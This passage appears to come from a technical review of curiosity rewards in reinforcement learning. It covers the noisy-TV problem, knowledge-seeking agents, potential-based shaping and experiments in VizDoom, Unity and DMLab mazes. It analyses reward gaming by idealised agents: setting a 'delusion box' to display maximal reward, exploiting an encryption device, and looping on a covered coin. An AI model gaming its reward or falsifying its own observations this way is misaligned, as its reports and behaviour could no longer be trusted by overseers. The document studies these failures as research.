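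The result is similar if running time carries a small penalty. Schmidhuber's own "speed prior" weighs explanations by both length and running time, and each doubling of the time counts about as much as one extra bit of program. Trying every *n*-bit seed then counts as about *n* + log₂ *n* bits, while simply storing the seed takes *n* bits, so the gain from the revelation is only about log₂ *n* bits. For a 256-bit seed that is 8 bits, and the same reasoning reduces Yudkowsky's 999,724 bits to roughly the same amount.

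This is the best theoretical defence of compression progress, but it doesn't help a real agent, because the calculation credits the agent with a search it could never finish. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber meant the reward for agents with limited computing power, and those are the agents that would gain from the key.

Looks's remedy is to weight compression progress by how important the data are, so that progress on books or human faces would earn reward but progress on a pseudo-random sequence would not. He thinks human curiosity works this way, since people care in advance about faces and relationships. But someone has to supply the weights, and a reward that depends on them is no longer a single principle from which science and art follow.

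Schmidhuber's 2008 proposal also has a practical defence. He presented curiosity as an aid to agents that have problems to solve but rarely receive external reward, and he noted that the real goal of many systems is not just to satisfy their curiosity. If β, the weight on the intrinsic reward, is small enough, a good task reward can outweigh the intrinsic reward from the device. But a small β also reduces the reward for genuine discoveries, so the designer has to find a value that limits the device's appeal and still encourages discovery.

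### Predicting where progress will come from

Looks thanked Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussing the problem with him but did not record Schmidhuber's view of it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) do not discuss the objection either in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. They are concerned that compression progress measures what the agent has already learned, whereas an agent choosing what to study next needs to know how much it will learn. They therefore define interestingness as expected future progress and ask whether past progress predicts it.

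Their main result concerns how long ago the agent last made progress. They imagine the agent trying more and more complex models of some data, and they measure complexity in bits. If the last improvement came at *m* bits and the agent has now reached *t* bits, the probability of any further improvement is roughly

$$2^{-(t-m)}$$

apart from a factor that depends on the length of the data. Each further bit without an improvement halves the chance of another. The size of earlier improvements hardly matters.

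This holds under two assumptions about where data come from. In one, a monkey types the data at random. In the other, it types a random program that produces the data. The second assumption is more optimistic because programs tend to produce data with hidden structure. If the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the complexity the agent has reached, expected progress is about 2,500 times higher under the second assumption. Under the speed prior, expected future progress is close to zero, because the agent would already have compressed anything that a quick program could produce.

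Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on three very simple computing systems. They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps each. The largest set had about 2.3 billion programs, written in Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. In all three systems, the longer the agent had gone without progress, the less progress remained on average.

An agent that followed this rule would soon give up on static and on the encrypted stream, which looks like static until the device reveals the key. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky for a first encounter.

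It is less useful once the agent has seen the device complete a cycle. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a mature system to learn which kinds of data tend to become compressible, so it would learn that streams from this device always do. Their account of context supports the same conclusion, since they call a new object most interesting when it allows a shorter description of what the agent already stores, as a cryptographic key does.

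Their proofs avoid the difficulty by measuring running time on an unusual scale, set by the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. Even fairly short programs can run for much longer than it takes to try 2²⁵⁶ keys. Brute-force decryption is trivial on this scale, so an encrypted stream counts as simple from the start. It would not count as simple in the experiments, which have a limit of 100,000 steps.

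### Agents that only want to know which world they are in

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to find out which environment it is in. It has no other task and needs no teacher to give it rewards. It begins with every deterministic world that a computer program could produce and gives each a prior weight, larger for simpler worlds. Each observation rules out the worlds inconsistent with it.

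The agent prefers histories to which it assigns low probability. In a deterministic setting, the probability of a history is the total weight of the worlds consistent with it, so an unlikely history rules out worlds with a large total weight. Suppose four worlds remain, each with weight ¼. One lever shows 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two, and a second lever shows 0 in all four. The agent pulls the first lever because doing so will leave a weight of ½, which is worth 1 bit, while pulling the second would leave a weight of 1, which is worth nothing.

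Orseau proved that, with a suitable planning horizon, this agent eventually behaves optimally in every world on its list. But the list contains only deterministic worlds, so the agent must treat the results of all future coin flips as fixed facts about its world. Ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways, each belonging to different worlds, and every flip halves the total weight of the worlds that remain possible. The agent therefore earns 1 bit per flip forever, as it would with a surprisal reward, so it has the noisy-TV problem too.

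Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent's list of possible worlds includes ones with randomness, and its reward is the information it gains about which world is the true one. "This coin is fair" is now a single hypothesis, and once the agent believes it, further flips give no reward. They claim that the agent doesn't count noise as information, that it learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it couldn't escape.

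Two coins illustrate the difference between the two agents. One is known to be fair, and the other lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, with equal probability. The first flip of either coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, so the 2011 reward is the same for both. The information gain is 0 for the fair coin and 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bit for the other. The expected total information gain from flipping the second coin cannot exceed 1 bit, however many times the agent flips it, because the agent began with only two equally likely possibilities.

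The same limit applies to any finite list of possible worlds. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely worlds can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its lifetime, and less if its actions never distinguish some of those worlds. If the list is infinite, the total may be unlimited, but it can grow very slowly. For example, a million flips of a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1 yield about 9 bits.

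In the 2013 paper's toy experiments, the agent behaved as the theory predicted. These results support the reasoning but provide little evidence about practical agents, because an agent that considers every computable world can't be built. An exact calculation is possible only with a short list of simple worlds.

Once these agents know how Yudkowsky's device works, their unlimited computing power also lets them derive the key from the first few hundred encrypted bits and predict the rest, so they don't earn the million-bit reward. The only randomness left is the key itself, which is 256 random bits per cycle. The 2011 agent counts those bits as facts about its world and earns 256 bits each cycle, while the 2013 agent counts them as noise and earns nothing.

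### A device that falsifies observations

An agent that can interfere with its own senses could give itself any observation it likes. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) by giving idealised agents a "delusion box", a device that sits between the agent and the world and changes its observations according to a program the agent chooses.

Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent. An agent that maximises an observed reward can set the box to display the highest reward permanently, and an agent with a goal defined by its observations can set the box to show that the goal has been reached. An agent rewarded for correct predictions can set the box to an output that never changes. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason to use the box, and Ring and Orseau conclude that it is the only one of the four that behaves completely as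 expected.

A program that the agent chooses to apply to its observations can't add information about the world, because the agent knows what the program does. If the true observation is heads or tails with equal probability, it carries 1 bit. A program that always shows heads leaves 0 bits, and one that swaps heads and tails still leaves 1 bit.

The strongest argument for information as a goal is probably that an agent can't learn about the world by looking at a picture it has made itself, whereas a convincing picture of success can satisfy many other goals.

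The argument assumes that the agent knows how its program transforms the data and can compute the consequences. A limited agent could use Yudkowsky's device, setting the box to encrypt its observations with a key it doesn't hold and to reveal the key later. If the agent is rewarded for compression progress, it has a reason to use the box. The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to learn about something its actions don't change.

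### The covered coin

A coin in a closed box shows why that last condition matters. The agent can either shake the box, which leaves the coin on a random face that the agent can't see, or lift the lid and look. It knows that the coin is fair, and it has just looked, so it knows which face is up.

Suppose the agent's reward is information gain about the coin's current face. Shaking the box reveals nothing, so an agent that scores only the next observation expects no reward from it. Looking again earns no reward either, because the agent already knows which face is up. If it has anything else to investigate, it will leave the box alone.

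An agent that plans two steps ahead predicts that shaking the box will make the next look worth 1 bit. It shakes, looks, gains 1 bit, and is back where it started, so it can average half a bit per step forever. If the rest of the room has only discoveries worth 0.1 bit each left, the agent will stay with the box, because two discoveries are worth 0.2 bit and one cycle of shaking and looking is worth 1 bit. Its calculations are correct, and after each look it knows something it didn't know a moment earlier.

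If the reward counts only information about fixed laws, such as the coin's bias, the agent gets no reward from the loop because it already knows that the coin is fair. If it didn't know the bias, the reward for looking would fade, as it does for the uncovered coin.

| What the reward counts | Shaking, scored one step ahead | Shaking and then looking |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the current face | 0 | 1 bit in every cycle |
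| Information about the bias, known to be fair | 0 | 0 |
| Information about the bias, unknown at first | 0 | 0.279 bit at first, then about 0.72/*n* after *n* looks |
| Change in knowledge of the current face, with losses counted | −1 bit | 0 |

Scoring one step at a time is a weak protection. An agent with nothing else to do is indifferent between its actions, so it may shake the box by accident, and looking is then worth 1 bit. Reinforcement learning also credits earlier actions for later rewards, so after shaking and looking a few times, an agent that maximises the discounted sum of one-step rewards will learn that shaking is valuable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop of shaking and looking is worth almost 50 bits when the agent decides to shake.

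But looking further ahead also helps, because most useful experiments need some preparation that reveals nothing in itself, such as focusing a microscope or walking to the next room. An agent that scored one step at a time would never choose to prepare. Looking ahead makes both the microscope and the shaken box attractive. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the computation needed for exact planning grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so such planning soon becomes impractical.

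A reward that counts only laws also has a drawback. A robot that has to bring someone their keys needs to know where the keys are, which is a fact about the current state of the house and not a law, so the reward gives it no reason to look for them.

### When a law can be drawn afresh

The distinction between states and laws is less clear than it appears in the covered coin example. Suppose a machine flips a coin with a fixed bias that its maker chose at random. To the agent, that bias is a law of the machine. Suppose also that pressing a button delivers a new machine with a new random bias.

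Each new machine has a fixed property for the agent to learn. The first flip yields 0.279 bit, the second 0.197 and the third 0.153. Pressing the button takes one step, during which the agent learns nothing. If the agent always makes the same number of flips before pressing, two is the best number, yielding 0.476 bit every three steps, or about 0.16 bit per step. This rate never declines, even though the agent is rewarded only for learning fixed properties and learns as an ideal Bayesian.

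One reply is that the agent has the wrong law in mind. On this view, the law is that the button delivers machines whose biases follow a certain distribution, and each machine's bias is a state. Once the agent is sure of the distribution, it learns nothing more about the law from new machines. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's ideal agent can take this view because the worlds it considers possible include one where the button delivers random machines.

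But the reply relies on the agent correctly separating general patterns from individual cases, and practical agents usually learn separate facts about separate objects. There is also no general reason to ignore individual cases. A biologist who already knows how species vary may still want to describe a new species. Whether pressing the button again is pointless or a reasonable way to collect examples depends on what the knowledge is for, which the information-gain formula doesn't include.

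### Counting knowledge that the agent throws away

In *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell analyze self-generated novelty through the value of the agent's knowledge. The title refers to a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which describes a learning problem by treating the agent's knowledge as part of its situation. Two agents in the same room are in different situations if only one knows where the exit is. The value of a situation has two parts, the value of the information the agent has gathered and the value it would have expected from being in that place before gathering it.

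In this framework, an intrinsic reward helps when it rises with the real value of the agent's situation and does harm when it doesn't. Prediction error often meets this condition in an unfamiliar room, but not in front of a noisy television. The condition also fails for the covered coin, because the agent earns a reward for every look even though knowing the current face has no value to the task.

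They build on an older technique called potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every situation a number, its potential Φ, and the intrinsic reward is the discounted change in that number:

$$r_t^{\text{intrinsic}} = \gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$$

In this version, Φ can depend on the agent's whole history *h*, and therefore on what it has learned. If the agent goes in a circle, its gains and losses cancel.

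Let Φ be 1 when the agent knows the current face and 0 when it doesn't, and let γ be 0.99. Looking after a shake earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. The next shake earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later. The two rewards cancel, so the loop earns nothing. The shake earns a negative reward because it destroys knowledge, a loss that the ordinary information reward does not count.

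The same correction would stop the agent from gaining net reward with the encryption device. Suppose that Φ is minus the size of the compressed history, and ignore discounting. The agent then loses 1,000,000 bits of reward when the encrypted stream arrives and gains 999,724 when it receives the key, a net loss of 276 bits per cycle. But this version also penalises every other observation that adds to the history, so an agent with no other reward would prefer the dark room, where there is nothing new to store. Schmidhuber's reward avoids this by not penalising new data, which is also why the agent can gain net reward from the device.

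Lidayan, Dennis and Russell prove that rewards of this form can't lead an agent that trains over many lifetimes to become a better learner to sacrifice real reward for intrinsic reward. They prove a similar protection for ordinary reinforcement learning if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. A running total of what the agent has learned about a finite set of laws could meet these conditions, but the total number of bits saved by compression could not, because it has no upper limit.

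This protection also means that the shaping rewards give the agent no lasting goal of its own. Over its lifetime they add up to the same amount whatever it does, though they can help it find a good strategy faster. They suit a designer who has a task in mind, but are no use to someone who wants what Schmidhuber and Orseau wanted, an agent that explores for the sake of knowledge alone.

### Leaving the experiments to people

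*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, proposes separating learning from acting. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model would generate theories that account for the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Scientists could also use the system to choose the experiment expected to provide the most information about which theory is correct.

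This proposal uses information gain in a favourable setting. It counts only information about a set of theories, so learning the current face of a covered coin doesn't count. People also decide whether to carry out the experiments the system suggests. They would see no point in shaking a box and looking inside it a thousand times, and they would probably recognise an encryption device as a trick.

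Some of the earlier difficulties could return in practice. Scientists rarely describe experiments one action at a time, so "shake the box and look" would be a single option, and one-step scoring would no longer protect against it. Avoiding the problem would then depend entirely on asking about theories rather than states. The button that delivers new machines is a harder case, because a question about theories would still include theories about each new machine.

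The separation also weakens if a laboratory connects the system to robots that run the highest-scoring experiment and feed the results back. Even if the system has no goals, the whole arrangement then chooses actions to maximise information gain, as a curious agent does. Unlike Schmidhuber's agent, though, a system that scores each experiment separately has no reason to prepare a situation that will make a later experiment more informative. It would have that reason if the laboratory asked it to plan a series of experiments, which a laboratory would eventually want.

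## Experiments that put a noise source in the room

An idealised agent exploits every weakness in its reward formula, but a real agent has only a few million steps of experience and a neural network that is still learning. It may never find a weakness, or may reach the goal despite it. Researchers can test this by adding a source of randomness to a simulated environment and comparing how agents perform with and without it.

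### Static over part of the view

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced ICM and tested it on noise. The experiment used a maze of nine rooms joined by corridors in VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom. The agent saw a grey image of 42 by 42 pixels and could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. Its only reward was 1 for finding a vest, and an attempt ended when it did so or after 2,100 steps. In the noise test, it started about 270 steps from the vest by the best route.

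The researchers replaced a fixed region covering 40% of the image with white noise. The agent could not influence the noise or walk away from it. They compared ICM with a version that predicts the raw pixels of the next image, and with the same learning algorithm with no curiosity reward. Their plots average three runs of each method.

Without the noise, both curious agents learned this task at about the same speed, while the agent without curiosity never found the vest. With the noise, ICM still learned it and the pixel-predicting agent did much worse. Pathak and colleagues report a perfect score for ICM in one place and success most of the time in another. With only three runs, the safest conclusion is that the noise did ICM little harm.

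It is not obvious why the pixel-predicting agent fails, because the noise is the same in every room and gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. The error from about 700 unpredictable pixels may hide the smaller error that an unfamiliar corridor would cause. Another possibility is that the agent avoids the vest because finding it ends the attempt and the steady reward from the noise. With a discount factor of 0.99, a curiosity reward of 0.01 at every step adds up to the same return as the vest, so above that level the agent does better by staying away from it. Pathak and colleagues did not test either explanation.

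To test whether any fluctuating reward would have helped the agent explore, they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers from three kinds of distribution, over a range of settings. None of these agents reached the goal.

### A television with a channel button

Burda and colleagues gave the agent some control over the noise. For their large-scale study, they built a nine-room maze in the Unity game engine. The agent starts in the first room, the farthest from the goal in the ninth. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers collected experience from 32 copies of the maze at once and averaged three runs.

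In the first runs, which had no television, an agent trained only on the task reward did not find the goal in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from. Agents that also received a reward for forward-prediction error usually learned to reach the goal every time. This was true both with inverse-dynamics features, the kind ICM uses, and with random features, which come from a network with fixed random weights.

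Then Burda and colleagues added a television to the maze and an action that changed its channel at random. They expected the television to be "an irresistible attraction". Learning became drastically slower with both kinds of features, but with long enough training some agents reached the goal consistently. They reported learning curves but not how many runs recovered, and three runs would be too few to estimate a rate.

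The paper reports a long delay that sometimes ends, but some later descriptions of the experiment overstate this result. Savinov and colleagues write that the agent learns to switch channels forever. OpenAI's web page *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* is closer to the paper. It compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine and says that the agent "sometimes gets trapped".

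A rough calculation shows how the delay could end. Suppose the agent is at the television and already knows about the goal, which is 200 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal's reward of 1 is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, to the agent now. A reward of *c* for every press, forever, is worth 100*c*, so the television is the better choice if *c* is above about 0.0013. If the agent learns a route that takes 100 steps, this threshold rises to about 0.0037. The reward per press also falls as the forward model learns what the channels look like on average, though it never reaches zero. The goal may become the better choice during training or may never do so, depending on whether the reward per press falls below the threshold.

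But the agent can only make this comparison after it has found the goal. Before that, the only alternatives to the television are unexplored rooms, whose novelty wears off. The television probably does most of its harm during this period.

### Why the same features can drop the static and keep the channel

Pathak and colleagues divide everything that can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, such as its own position; things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle someone else is driving; and things it can't control that don't affect it, such as leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tried to predict the pixels of the leaves would stay curious about them forever. The researchers argue that good features should include the first two groups and leave out the third.

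To keep static out of the features, Pathak and colleagues train them to reveal the agent's action. In the VizDoom test, the static looks the same whether the agent moves forward or stands still. A feature that records the static doesn't help identify the action, so training does not push the network to learn one. The training objective also includes the forward model's error, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8 for identifying the action, so features full of static would increase the total error.

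The television in the Unity maze is different because the screen contains evidence of what the agent did. If the agent does nothing, its view stays the same. If it presses the channel button, only the picture on the screen changes, so the network has to use the picture to identify a button press.

To identify a button press, the features only need to record that the picture has just changed. The networks in the Unity maze receive the last four images, so they can detect a change, and the forward model could predict it perfectly from the action. But features that record which picture is on the screen also reveal a button press, because the network that identifies the action can compare the features from before and after it. Training the features to identify the action does not rule this out. If the network learns such features, the forward model has to predict the next picture, which is impossible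 because the channel is random. Training that discards the static can therefore still let in the channel noise. The slower learning in the Unity maze fits this explanation, but Burda and colleagues do not report what their features recorded.

The television falls outside the three groups because the agent controls when the picture changes but not what it changes to. Pathak and colleagues claim that their agent gets no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states, but their argument covers only unpredictable things that are independent of the agent's actions. *CIG* deliberately builds environments that mix control and randomness, including a maze where a simulated four-legged robot can give the walls new random colours as often as it likes without moving anywhere.

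Random features have no filter in either case. They encode whatever the fixed network happens to respond to, so the television unsurprisingly slowed those agents too.

The two experiments use different mazes, learning algorithms and image sizes, so they aren't a controlled comparison of the two kinds of noise.

### A screen that follows the agent

Savinov and colleagues tried both kinds of noise in the same mazes, using DMLab, a 3D research platform that generates a new maze with new wall textures for every episode. An episode lasts two minutes of game time, and the agent earns a reward of 10 each time it reaches the goal, then restarts at a random place. The researchers trained on hundreds of mazes, tested on hundreds of others, and ran every method 30 times. In the harder version of the task, the agent never starts in the same room as the goal.

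The "television" was the lower right quarter of the agent's view, so it moved with the agent. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024), which reuses the test for a different method, gives its size as 42 by 42 pixels. In one condition, the screen showed new static at every step. In another, the static changed only when the agent used a special action. In the remaining conditions, the special action switched the screen to a random animal picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30.

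The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without curiosity. The researchers compared it with PPO plus ICM and two versions of their own method, episodic curiosity. Episodic curiosity stores views from the current episode and rewards the agent when a trained network estimates that the present view is more than about five actions away from all of them. A new channel is only one action away from the old one, so it should get no reward. In one version the network trains beforehand on random wandering, and in the other it trains alongside the agent. The last method, the Grid Oracle, rewards the agent for entering new squares of the floor. It uses the agent's true position, which the other methods do not have.

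The table gives the average reward per episode in the harder mazes.

| Method | No television | Static at every step | Static on action | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without curiosity | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Episodic curiosity, trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.4 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
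| Episodic curiosity, trained alongside | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 |
| Grid Oracle | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 |

ICM did somewhat better than the no-curiosity baseline before the television was added and worse in all five conditions afterwards. The smallest of these gaps, 0.4 points, could be chance, but the pattern suggests that the noise changed ICM's reward from slightly helpful to harmful.

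The Grid Oracle's results are a reason for caution, though, because its reward depends only on position. No picture can attract it, yet it lost about a third of its score in every condition. The noise must therefore have made the task harder in some other way, most likely by covering a quarter of the policy's view as it navigates. In the easier mazes, adding static at every step lowered the score of PPO without curiosity from 27.0 to 11.6 and ICM's from 23.8 to 7.7. The two losses are almost equal, so ICM's drop there is little evidence about curiosity.

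The Grid Oracle can also serve as a baseline for the other methods. With static at every step, the version of episodic curiosity that trains alongside the agent lost 36% of its score in the harder mazes, against 35% for the Grid Oracle. When the static changed only on the agent's action, it lost 69% and the Grid Oracle still lost 35%. The easier mazes show the same pattern, with both methods losing 32% when the static was constant, and losses of 55% against 31% when the agent triggered it. Static that runs by itself therefore seems to have hurt this method about as much as it hurt the Grid Oracle, while static that the agent can trigger did extra damage. Savinov and colleagues call their method reasonably robust, which is fair in comparison with ICM but overstates how well it handled the action-triggered static.

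ICM's scores do not differ in this way. In the harder mazes, it scored 6.0 with static at every step and 5.7 with action-triggered static. In the easier ones, it scored 7.7 and 7.6. If its features had filtered out only the static that the agent could not influence, the scores with static at every step should have been clearly higher. The features may still have done this without visibly affecting the score, since the policy receives the whole image either way. ICM's agents were also distracted by the gadget they carried, which they tended to fire at the walls even without a television. But the experiment does not support the idea that inverse-dynamics features protect an agent's performance from uncontrollable noise.

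The amount of randomness mattered less than one would expect from the formulas. A random choice among 30 pictures has an entropy of just under 5 bits. A frame of static has at least 1,764 × 8 = 14,112 bits, because each pixel takes one of 256 values independently. A surprisal reward on the raw image would therefore be nearly 3,000 times as large for the static. ICM still did slightly better with action-triggered static than with 30 pictures, perhaps because its features summarise each image in a few hundred numbers, which differ more between two animal pictures than between two frames of static.

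### Time in the noisy room and success at the task

These experiments all measure task performance, which is only indirect evidence of attraction. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* also reports how long the agents stayed near the noise. Its environment is a square maze of four rooms, 11 units on each side. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right. The agent moves continuously, and the researchers divide the floor into cells only to count how much of it the agent has visited.

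The noise source was an extra coordinate in the agent's observation. In the bottom left room, it took a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step. Everywhere else it was 0.

One agent learned with PPO from a weighted sum of the task reward and the RND reward. The other was goal-conditioned and had no separate curiosity reward. It received a description of the goal and moved towards states whose representations were similar to the goal's. It learned these representations from which states tended to follow which. As it searched a region without finding the goal, the region's representation gradually became less similar to the goal's, so the agent looked elsewhere. The researchers ran each method at least five times and trained the RND agent for 300,000 steps.

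The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as large a share of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, and this continued after it had found the goal. The noise lowered the RND agent's success rate from 90% to about 80%, and the goal-conditioned agent's from 98% to about 90%.

These figures are compatible because an episode counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal at any point. An agent that lingers in the noisy room and then walks to the goal scores the same as one that goes straight there. Time in the room measures how strongly the noise attracts the agent, while success also depends on whether the episode leaves enough time to reach the goal. With a shorter time limit, the same attraction might have reduced success much more. A difference of three points between the two losses, from as few as five runs, is too small to show that either agent copes better.

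The ratio of two to four also has more than one possible cause. It compares two methods in the same noisy maze, not the RND agent with and without noise. In the usual four-room layout, the bottom left room lies on one of the two routes from the start to the goal, so agents spend some of their time there just passing through. The goal-conditioned agent is also given the goal, where the extra coordinate is 0, so most observations in the noisy room differ from the goal in a way that may help the agent move on.

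Without noise, coverage, the share of cells that each agent visited, was 0.82 for the RND agent and 0.90 for the goal-conditioned agent. With noise, it was 0.91 for the RND agent and 0.36 for the goal-conditioned agent. The researchers counted each value of the random coordinate as a separate cell, which increased the number of cells from 121 to 371. These totals fit a noisy room of 25 floor cells with 11 levels each, which would make up 275 of the 371 cells. An agent cannot choose which level it gets, so it visits these cells mainly by staying in the room. With noise, high coverage is therefore largely another measure of time spent there.

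A second experiment suggests that randomness was not the only cause. The researchers removed the noise and added a third dimension that the agents could move through freely, although the start and goal were both at zero in that dimension. The RND agent covered 65% of the enlarged space and the goal-conditioned agent about 40%. RND rewards unfamiliar observations regardless of why they are unfamiliar, so it also sends the agent into places that are predictable but irrelevant to the task.

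### What a planted source can establish

When experimenters plant the noise themselves, they know exactly what is random. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a 30-by-30 grid in which every cell shows a 200-pixel picture. In one half the pictures are learnable, and in the other the environment draws new ones at random. The experiment can therefore measure how well the agent's model predicts the learnable half, which is what curiosity is supposed to improve. It also tests RND with either the agent's position or the picture as input. The position contains no noise, so comparing the two versions shows how much of RND's behaviour is due to the pictures. Hou and colleagues planted similar noise to test a corrected reward.

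*Curiosity-Critic* also shows why the number of runs matters. One of its baselines moves at random and has no curiosity reward to mislead it. Its final prediction error was between 2.0 and 2.3 in four of five runs, and 3.1 in the fifth. If chance alone can cause a difference of that size, three runs per method, as in the ICM test and the Unity maze, can reveal only large effects.

Experiments with planted noise cannot show how often agents meet such traps elsewhere, because the designer chose the source, put it within reach and decided how much reward it gives. Burda and colleagues built their television because they had not seen the problem in their experiments on games. Their result shows that a prediction-error agent can get stuck, and a designer can make the problem milder or worse by changing the distance to the goal or the weight on curiosity. Few ordinary environments resemble Savinov's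 mazes, where the screen never leaves the agent's view, or the world in *Curiosity-Critic*, half of which is noise.

These tests are also a poor guide to self-generated novelty because every draw is independent of the ones before it. A channel stays on the screen until the next press and has no effect on what comes next. After a hundred presses, the agent has built nothing and is in the same situation as after one.

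Marks on a wall behave differently because they remain and combine. If the agent can mark or leave blank each tile on a wall of 20, the wall has 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million. The agent can produce any of them on purpose, without randomness.

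## Experiments on rewards designed to ignore noise

Researchers usually test corrected curiosity rewards against static or random pictures, and rarely against marks that stay where the agent put them. Some corrections subtract an estimate of the noise, some reward only improvement, and some compare several models or look at the outcome again afterwards. Most work well against the noise their designers chose, but several do worse against noise chosen by someone else.

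### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, gave the forward model two outputs. One is the usual prediction of the next observation. The other is a variance for each element of the observation, which says how far off the model expects that prediction to be. The reward of this "aleatoric mapping agent" is the squared error minus the variances:

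$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{\mu}_{t+1} \rVert^2 - \eta \sum_i \hat{\sigma}_i^2$$

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. After each batch of experience, training adjusts both outputs to reduce

$$\sum_i \left[ \frac{(s_i - \hat{\mu}_i)^2}{\hat{\sigma}_i^2} + \lambda \log \hat{\sigma}_i^2 \right]$$

The first term reduces the penalty for a large error when the model predicts a large variance, and the second penalizes large predicted variances, with weight λ. For a fixed average squared error, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals that error divided by λ. Once the model has learned all it can about a source, its average squared error equals the noise variance, so the reward subtracts η/λ times that variance. If η and λ are equal, the average reward for the fair coin is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

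The simplest test used images of handwritten digits and had no agent. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward from a model that minimised plain squared error stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the reward from the two-output model ended up the same for both kinds of pair.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues then tested agents in mazes of four and six rooms from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. When the agent chose the otherwise useless "done" action, random integers replaced about half of its next observation. They ran each method five times and counted the distinct states each agent visited. The noise greatly reduced exploration by the agent with the plain prediction-error reward but hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agent.

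The choice of η and λ mattered a lot, though. The researchers also varied both in MiniGrid and in the game Super Mario Bros. The table arranges their results by η/λ, the multiple of the noise that an ideally trained model would subtract. It shows states visited for MiniGrid and the greatest distance covered for Mario.

| Environment | η | λ | η/λ | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
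| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 115 | 107 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |

The Mario results roughly match the formula's prediction. Agents that subtracted at least the full noise coped with the television, and those that subtracted less did worse with it than without it. In MiniGrid, subtracting exactly the full noise failed completely, and the agent needed to subtract five to twenty times that amount. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which make the network less likely to predict variance.

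Clipping may also contribute. The MiniGrid experiments set negative rewards to zero, which stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and a model has learned these odds. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the squared error is 0.01 for heads and 0.81 for tails, and the variance is 0.09. Subtracting the variance from the squared error gives a reward of −0.08 for heads and 0.72 for tails, which averages zero. With clipping, the reward for heads becomes zero, so the average stays at 0.072 per flip indefinitely. Subtracting ten times the variance also removes this remaining reward.

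A designer who doesn't know in advance what the noise looks like would have trouble choosing η and λ. In Mario, the setting that performed best without a television performed worst with one.

### Methods that were supposed to be immune

Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested other exploration methods that researchers had expected to work despite noise. In MiniGrid, RND explored well without the television but poorly with it. Ensemble disagreement, which rewards the agent where several forward models make different predictions, kept its advantage with the television present.

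The researchers added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with tiles of a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The policy learned from the curiosity reward alone, and they measured the game score over five runs. Without the added action, RND and ICM both beat the two methods that predict raw pixels, one of which was the aleatoric mapping agent. With it, RND, ICM and the ensembles all fell into the noisy-TV trap. In Mario the researchers also tried uniformly random pixels, and again only the aleatoric mapping agent avoided collapse. The ensembles did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs.

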